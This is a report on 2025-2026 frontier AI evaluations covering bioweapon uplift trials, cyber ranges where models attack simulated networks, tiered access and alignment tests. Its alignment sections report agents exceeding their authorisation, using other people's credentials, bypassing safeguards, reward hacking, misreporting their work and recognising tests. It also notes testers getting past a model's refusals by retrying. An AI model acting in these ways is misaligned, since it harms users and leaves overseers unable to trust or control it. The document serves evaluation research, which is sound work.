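Benchmarks may greatly exaggerate how much a model helps a novice. AI models had already outperformed experts on troubleshooting questions, yet the people who used them were no more likely to complete the core tasks. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific genetic sequences and supplies, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

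Claude Opus 4, the model tested in the planning trial, was also one of the models that participants in the laboratory trial could use. The two trials differed in their tasks and participants, but together they suggest that a model can greatly improve a written plan without helping as much with practical work.

The other interpretation is that the trial was too small to detect an important effect and its models are now too old. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. They calculated that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Most participants also had little practice in getting good help from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and more capable models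 have been released since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

These interpretations are compatible. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly change what an average novice could do in eight weeks, and that a high benchmark score does not prove such an effect. It is poor evidence about 2026 models, or about unusually persistent people who are good at using models. A release decision has to consider those people as well as the average participant.

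Repeating the trial with current models would be valuable, but it would need many more people. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%, using a one-sided 5% significance test. Researchers could reduce that number by choosing easier tasks or giving people more time, so that more finished. The original trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. Including these would make a new trial more realistic, but fewer people would succeed.

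### CB-1, CB-2 and the 2026 Claude models

Anthropic's 2026 policy has separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with new ones. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the policy, says the first threshold, CB-1, covers significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and in using them. CB-2 covers new chemical and biological weapons, which require much rarer expertise.

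Anthropic has reworded its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer version requires a model to be able to effectively replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet, because a model could be very useful to a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, although it believed that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

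In its *Transparency Hub*, a set of system card summaries, Anthropic (2026) says it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that the company had already treated that way as a precaution. Anthropic still does not claim to have proved that any of these models crossed the threshold. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month, it said it was difficult to be fully confident whether any model had.

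For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on expert red-teaming. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had the same weaknesses. It struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce specialists on a team and therefore had not reached the threshold.

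The conclusion is reasonable if a model must be able to replace specialists to meet the threshold, but it leaves open how much the model could speed up a team that already has specialists. Anthropic partly addressed this by giving Opus 5.5 stronger safeguards than it uses for its less capable CB-1 models. These safeguards also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. In practice, there is now a level of protection between the two thresholds.

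These tests depend heavily on the few people who do the red-teaming. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the same judgement about the earlier model, notes that the judgement depended on tests that require a lot of human work. Anthropic does not repeat all of that work for every release. It tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, with automated tests alone, and inferred it was below CB-2 because more capable models were.

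That inference is usually safe, but it assumes that automated tests rank the models correctly for this danger. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of genetic sequences, but Anthropic gave more weight to Haiku 5.5's difficulty in using those predictions to design new sequences and in carrying out longer research tasks. If the experts had underestimated Opus 5.5, the assessments of smaller models that rely on the Opus 5.5 assessment would also be less reliable.

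### What the published reports leave out

Outsiders can check these judgements only if developers explain how they tested their models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 things that a report on chemical and biological benchmarks should cover. They include the test's format and scoring, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how humans performed and what the results mean.

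Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had also worked on the standard, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, all from spring 2025, because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. On any single test, however, the o3 and Opus 4 reports each met at most 11 of the criteria that applied, and the Gemini report met at most five.

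The companies could fix some of the gaps by copying each other. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its VCT results, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out, but it omitted the human scores that the others included. Readers could therefore see that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added the missing scores and found that the model had beaten experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

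None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, so a reader could not tell whether Anthropic's 33 private questions about biological weapons tested simple recall or complicated planning. They also did not fully describe how the testers had prompted the models or what tools they had provided, so it is hard to judge whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testers did too little to draw it out. Companies have good reason to keep some of this private because it could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the dangerous details from examples and having an independent reviewer confirm the rest.

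The reports also did not specify what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI has since published pass marks for GPT-6 Astra, but no rule for combining them. For automated AI research, Anthropic reports in its summary for Opus 5.5 that the model scored 55.8% on an internal test, and that it would expect a model that could replace its research staff to reach 85%. For new biological and chemical weapons, the summary describes the model's weaknesses but gives no comparable figure.

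The comparison covers only three reports from one season, and its authors had to use judgement in applying the criteria. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Their standard applies only to benchmarks, so it does not measure how well developers report the red-teaming and human trials that now matter most to developers' decisions.

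## Tests of cyber offence

In cyber offence, unlike in biology, testers can let a model carry out a complete attack on their own computers. The main difficulty is building a target that resembles those real attackers face.

### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which come from competitions for human hackers. Testers hide a piece of text, called the flag, in a system with a known weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, sorts its challenges into four levels of difficulty. The easiest level suits someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest typically requires ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*,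 no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The model also has an advantage over a real attacker, because it can assume there is a weakness to find.

Testers can remove that advantage by asking a model to find unknown flaws in real software. Such a flaw cannot have appeared in the training data as a solved problem, and finding one is directly useful to an attacker. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at this. But these searches make poor benchmarks. If a model finds nothing, testers cannot tell whether it missed a flaw or there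 was none. The software's maker may also fix the easy flaws before testers try a later model. Outsiders cannot safely see the evidence until the flaw is fixed.

A working attack on one program is only part of a break-in. An intruder also has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable. Evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network, to test whether a model can carry out these steps in sequence without losing track of its plan.

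### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the steps into nine milestones and give the model standard hacking tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

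In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average and had never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It was still making progress at the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, a later version of Mythos Preview. It finished the first range in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier checkpoint, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. That improvement is weak evidence by itself, because if the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time by chance. However, the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed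 before, in three of ten attempts. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one may therefore be relying on an out-of-date result.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed this test because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure did not show that it lacked the skills to attack the equipment.

Nobody defends either range. A model can scan every machine or try thousands of passwords without being penalised for setting off an alarm. At a real company, one alarm might lead a security team to disconnect the machine and end the attack. These ranges therefore cannot show whether a model can avoid detection or recover when defenders respond.

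AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security reported that AISI had found the model could not reliably attack hardened networks, but AISI had not yet tested it on one.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a more secure range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps and advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range follows many recommended security practices, and its designers did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

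AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
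| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cyber range went from impossible to easy for models so quickly that its success rate no longer distinguishes the two newest ones. Time and cost still distinguish them, and both matter to attackers, who could afford to try hundreds of networks at $168 each.

The models received an objective but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

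However, a configuration error let the models connect to internal services without first breaking in from outside. AISI acknowledged that this meant they started from a position of "assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version.

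Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature because it did not work well with the simulation. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most companies now use.

Some of these differences made the range easier than a real network, but others probably made it harder, since Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many real company networks. He also said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation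 or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own.

### Which parts of the thresholds tests can measure

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this in two ways: by running "end-to-end cyber operations" on its own against "reasonably hardened targets", or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" without human help.

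There are also two ways to reach the Critical threshold. A model with tools reaches it if, without human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits of "all severity levels" for many critical systems that are in real use and well protected. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches the threshold if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

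| Wording | Closest existing test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "end-to-end cyber operations" | The Last Ones, Zero Energy | Getting into the network and avoiding defenders |
| "reasonably hardened targets" | Zero Energy | How much security is reasonable |
| "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Searches for flaws in real software | Which flaws attackers would find useful |
| "removes existing bottlenecks" | None | What currently limits attackers |
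| "all severity levels", "many" systems | Expert tests on a few products | Whether the results apply to other systems |
| "novel strategies" | Expert review of what a model did in a range | How new a method has to be |

Tests are much better at measuring technical success than at showing whether a model removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, which is the central question for the High threshold. To answer this question, researchers would need to know whether attackers lack skill, time, money or a way to profit from a break-in, and then measure how much the model helps. AISI's results cannot answer it because AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

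Zero Energy is close to the second description of Critical. The models were given only a goal and worked out their own methods for attacking a hardened target, although the goal, recovering an administrator's password data, was narrow. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached Critical. AISI's judgement is reasonable, but because of the configuration error, the range did not test the whole attack from outside the network.

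### Progress faster than the thresholds anticipate

AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

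In a year, the length would grow about 2.8 times if it doubled every 8 months, as the slower estimate has it, and almost sixfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. A developer that planned its safeguards around the slower estimate could need them much sooner than it expected.

The doubling time calculated in February stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it does not depend on one unusual result. The length of task that the newest models can complete is much less certain, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. This makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do, so a developer deciding on a release should not treat these figures as an upper limit.

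One problem with fast progress is that it leaves developers less time to prepare between one threshold and the next. OpenAI wrote its current cyber thresholds in April 2025, first treated a model as High in February 2026, and judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in September. It had about seven months to move from the safeguards for High to those for Critical.

Tests also go out of date while people are building them. At the February rate, the length of the tasks models could complete would have more than doubled in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A developer that wants a useful test for next year's models has to build one that this year's models fail completely, which leaves little evidence of whether the test is good.

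OpenAI's threshold can also rise or fall while its wording stays the same. "Reasonably hardened" depends on what defenders normally do, and they may use AI to improve their security. "Existing bottlenecks" depends on what limits attackers at the time, and earlier models may have removed some of those limits.

### GPT-5.3-Codex as High

Before OpenAI first designated a model High in cybersecurity, it judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be very capable but below High, and predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". It also placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High, although it described that model's cyber abilities as significantly stronger.

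When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it took the precaution of treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. It had done the same in biology.

The security company Irregular ran its own tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the mixed results show why the evidence was unclear. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model was strong on limited, well-defined tasks, such as explaining flaws and finding configuration mistakes. It was weak at long-term planning and at reasoning about how to avoid detection, and it completed none of the scenarios in a benchmark called CyScenarioBench. Irregular described High as a cautious classification that early-warning scores can trigger.

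These results suggest that the model could not automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. But it may have been close to automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which would have been enough for a High rating. A developer that waited for a model to complete a long scenario would have missed that possibility.

The designation led to new restrictions but did not stop the release. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal login details. Automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of use.

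A model with High cyber ability may also be able to get around the software that confines and monitors it. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model, as well as safeguards against misuse before public release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the case for tiered access

Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the company considered it too powerful for general release. Anthropic gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme it announced at the same time. The security company Palo Alto Networks was one of the launch partners.

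This is an example of tiered access, in which a developer offers different abilities to different groups of users. It suits cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often need the same help, such as finding a flaw that one would exploit and the other would fix. Companies also routinely pay specialists to attack their systems and report what they find. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers had models search its own cloud systems for mistakes. An automated monitor that saw only the models' actions could easily mistake this for an attack.

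A simple decision to release or withhold such a model would therefore work badly. If the developer gives everyone full access, attackers can use the model at once, while defenders still have to find each flaw, fix it and distribute the repair. Withholding it deprives defenders of a useful tool, and other people may soon build a similar one anyway.

Tiered access can give defenders a head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The best open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones for most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. After a developer releases an open model, nobody can reliably monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. When one open model refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers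 got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

A limited release also lets the developer check who its users are, watch how they use the model and expand access gradually if nothing goes wrong. Meanwhile, a public version with stricter safeguards can serve people who only need ordinary coding help. That version needs its own safeguard evaluation, because AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards off.

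### Objections to tiered access

Most organisations that need protection are outside the early-access programme. A partner that finds a flaw in widely used software can help them by reporting it to the maker, but only if they install the fix. The partner cannot repair a hospital's badly configured network or replace its old servers. Large technology companies are the most likely to qualify for early access, yet they already have the best security teams. A developer could partly solve this by giving early access to firms that protect many smaller organisations.

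A head start is also useful only if defenders can act on what they learn. A model might find hundreds of flaws in the time it takes a company to test and install a few fixes. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can maintain them. Many would find that difficult even with early warning.

Checking users' identities does not prevent all misuse. An employee of a trusted company may misuse the model, or a criminal may steal the employee's account. Each new partner helps defenders but adds more employees and accounts through which the model could be misused. Limits on users also do not protect against a model that attacks systems without being asked.

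Developers have their own interests in deciding who gets access to a model. A company may favour large customers, and calling a model too dangerous for the public is also a good way to advertise it. AISI's tests provided independent evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but could not establish whether Anthropic had chosen the right partners. These decisions would be easier to trust if developers published their criteria for access and let an outside body hear appeals from organisations they had turned down.

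Restricting a model may also achieve little if attackers can get a similar one from a less careful developer. GPT-5.5 equalled the first published result for the restricted Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within about a month.

These are good reasons to design the tiers carefully, but most apply at least as strongly to full release. The case for withholding a model from everyone is stronger when its developer is far ahead of competitors or when defenders cannot use the extra time. In cybersecurity, the delay is likely to be short, as Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

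## Tests of alignment-related behaviour

Developers increasingly sell their models as agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a browser or command line. Even when the customer is honest and approved, an agent might delete files, use a password it came across or give a false account of its work. Propensity evaluations test for this behaviour before release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month, because of poor results on such tests.

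### What developers measure

AI models commonly deceive users about the work they have done. A coding agent may report a check it never ran, or leave out an obstacle it never got past. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for this that the company built with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for deception. The tests count "covert actions", in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information.

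An agent exceeds its authorisation when it does something the user or the developer has not allowed. It might ignore an explicit refusal, expose private data or attack a computer unrelated to its task.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes it. Models can learn this during reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. hugobowne's *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of reward hacking on tasks done through a computer's graphical interface. Even when told not to cheat, Mythos Preview did so 3.8% of the time, compared with 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

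Sabotage is more serious and harder to test for. A model might undermine the controls on its own behaviour or interfere with the training of its successor. In 2025, OpenAI regarded such harmful scheming as a future risk, but it has become a more practical concern now that models do much of AI research.

### Scripted scenarios and automated auditors

In a scripted scenario, testers give the model a task that contains an obstacle or a temptation and check what it does. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra heeded warnings and whether it was honest with users when its search tool was broken. Another test included a honeypot, a planted opportunity to break the rules, in a set of difficult hacking problems. Because the scenarios stay the same, testers can compare one model with the next and notice when a behaviour gets worse.

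These tests are less informative if the developer has trained the model on similar situations, because the model could learn to avoid planted traps without becoming more reliable elsewhere. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test related to training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

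Automated auditors look for failures that nobody has written a test for. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described giving AI agents a lot of computing power to find ways another model might misbehave. An auditor can change the task, see how the model responds and adjust its next attempt. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that were in the way, and fabricating replacements for lost records without telling the user. OpenAI checks these findings and turns some of them into fixed tests.

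Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique of another Anthropic assessment, objects that the models grading the results came largely from the same family as the model under test. Such graders may share the tested model's assumptions and overlook the same problems. Repeating the grading with another developer's models would be a simple way to find out how much this matters.

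### Replays, internal use and interpretability

OpenAI tests new models by replaying real tasks. It takes past conversations, removes details that identify the user, and has the new model continue from the same point. When the new model uses a tool, another model simulates the tool's response from a snapshot of the original files.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, compared forecasts from replays with behaviour after release. It focused on kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays were more accurate than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons. The comparisons are few, but they are direct evidence that a test can predict behaviour in real use.

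Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the software security company Socket. In one case, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. The difference between the two totals is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

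Developers also review how agents behave when their own staff use them. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. Few test writers would have anticipated that misunderstanding. But researchers' tasks differ from customers' tasks, and monitors miss some failures. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents the developer from learning what the model would have done next.

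Interpretability methods examine a model's internal activity for information that its words and actions do not reveal. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that the model recognised these actions as violations while taking them. This helps developers decide what to fix, since clearer instructions would help if the model had misunderstood a rule but might do little otherwise.

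### Why a pass mark is harder to set

Testers can compare a model's virology score with an expert's, but there is no obvious human standard for how often an agent may exceed its authority. An employer might tolerate an employee who ignores one formatting instruction in a hundred, but fire one who ignores safety instructions at the same rate. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm each failure does and how many tasks the model performs, and a single percentage for a mixed set of tests shows neither.

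The measured failure rate also depends heavily on the scenario. Testers can raise it with a stronger temptation or lower it with a clearer warning. More elicitation solves this problem for capability tests but not for alignment tests, because an auditor that works hard to provoke a failure learns that the failure is possible but not how often users will encounter it.

A standard can be too strict. An agent that asked permission before every step would never exceed its authority, but it would be almost useless. Developers want agents that keep going when a task is difficult and stop when they reach a restriction, but a model may have trouble telling the two situations apart.

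Developers often judge a model against its predecessor rather than a fixed threshold, though xAI's limit on dishonesty in the MASK test is a rare exception. A comparison is easier to make, but small declines can add up unnoticed over successive models, just as small gains in biology capabilities can. It can also make a mediocre model look good because the previous one was bad.

### How much a clean result proves

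A model that passes every test can still fail many times when people use it on a large scale. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no failures. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times a day if it handled a million daily tasks.

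If no run fails, testers can estimate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they therefore need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that limit allows per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 54,218 (the size of OpenAI's replay for Astra) | 0.0055% | 55 |
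| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

In OpenAI's replay, Astra received 34 flags, or about 630 per million tasks, although some of the flagged actions may have done little harm.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Testers could reach 300,000 runs by repeating 300 scenarios 1,000 times each, but if the model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, they would learn little more than from 300 runs, and the upper limit would be closer to 1%.

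Some failures are too harmful to tolerate even at rates too low for ordinary tests to measure. If a model would do something disastrous once in a million tasks, a replay of 54,218 tasks would have only about a 5% chance of including an example. OpenAI cites the rarity of some failures as a reason to use auditors, which can concentrate on the situations where failures are most likely. It is reassuring if an auditor searches well and finds nothing, but its attempts are not a sample of real use, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

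### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had abandoned the release. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for telling users accurately what work it had done. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had held the model back.

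GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It also did not always disclose which actions it had and had not taken. Together, these problems are worse than either alone, because a user who receives a false report may never discover that the agent exceeded its authority.

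Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Training that rewards a model for overcoming obstacles may also make it more likely to treat a restriction as an obstacle to overcome.

OpenAI named the regressions but released no scores with its explanation, so outsiders do not know how often the model exceeded its authority, how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra, or what result would have been good enough. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but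 said that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

OpenAI intends to investigate the cause, use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and train them with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the problem. OpenAI could provide better evidence of a fix by using new tests that played no part in the training.

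### Why other models shipped

Other OpenAI models of 2026 had worrying results, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The company also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although one kind of misreporting had become more common. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

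| Model | Alignment results | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 models more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed the user's intent | Released in July |
| GPT-6 Astra | About half as many serious flags as Sol in replayed tasks | Released in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Less honest about its work than its predecessor, and worse at staying within its scope | Shelved in September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports | Released in November |

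OpenAI does not reject every model that gets worse in some way. It may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the decline was large or because the model got worse in two related ways, but outsiders cannot tell without the scores. Shelving it was also less disruptive than shelving GPT-6 Astra would have been, because customers could keep using the earlier model.

The case for GPT-6 Astra rested partly on the claim that it was better aligned than Sol. Sol was a low standard, because its generation of models had become worse at respecting users' intentions. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI drew unjustified conclusions from the tests and that some of the apparent improvements could be warning signs.

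AISI also obtained a result that seems to contradict OpenAI's. It tested whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, without being asked. In a simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published this result on 28 September, more than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release.

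Both results can be correct. OpenAI's replays sampled its staff's everyday coding tasks, while AISI created a situation in which an attack was possible and useful. Astra could behave better than Sol in most work and still be more dangerous in the few situations that resemble AISI's. It is also a much better hacker than Sol, so it may have completed attacks that Sol would have tried but failed to complete. Both possibilities matter for a release decision, since a model that attacks more often because it is more capable still does more harm.

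AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. For the public release, OpenAI kept such safeguards on and added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever the model used tools. The 29.2% figure therefore does not estimate how often customers' agents would complete such an attack, but it does mean that the release's safety depended more on those safeguards than OpenAI's own alignment results would suggest.

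Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and in its system card assessed the risk from the model's alignment as "low". Readers cannot use this rating to rank the two models, because the companies used different tests and answered different questions. A risk rating can account for what a model can do and what would stop it, whereas Jain's explanation concerned whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved well enough to be a product. A model could fail OpenAI's standard and still pose a low risk of serious harm.

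Anthropic has also accepted slight declines in alignment. In June, it described Mythos 5 as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, roughly equal to Opus 4.8, and better aligned than every other earlier Claude model. It went ahead with the model despite finding reckless actions.

### Evaluation awareness

These results are harder to interpret if models can tell when they are being tested. Evaluators most often measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run.

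Measurements from 2026 mostly show high or rising awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, and OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were an exception. The news site Forkast reports that Sol mentioned an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5.

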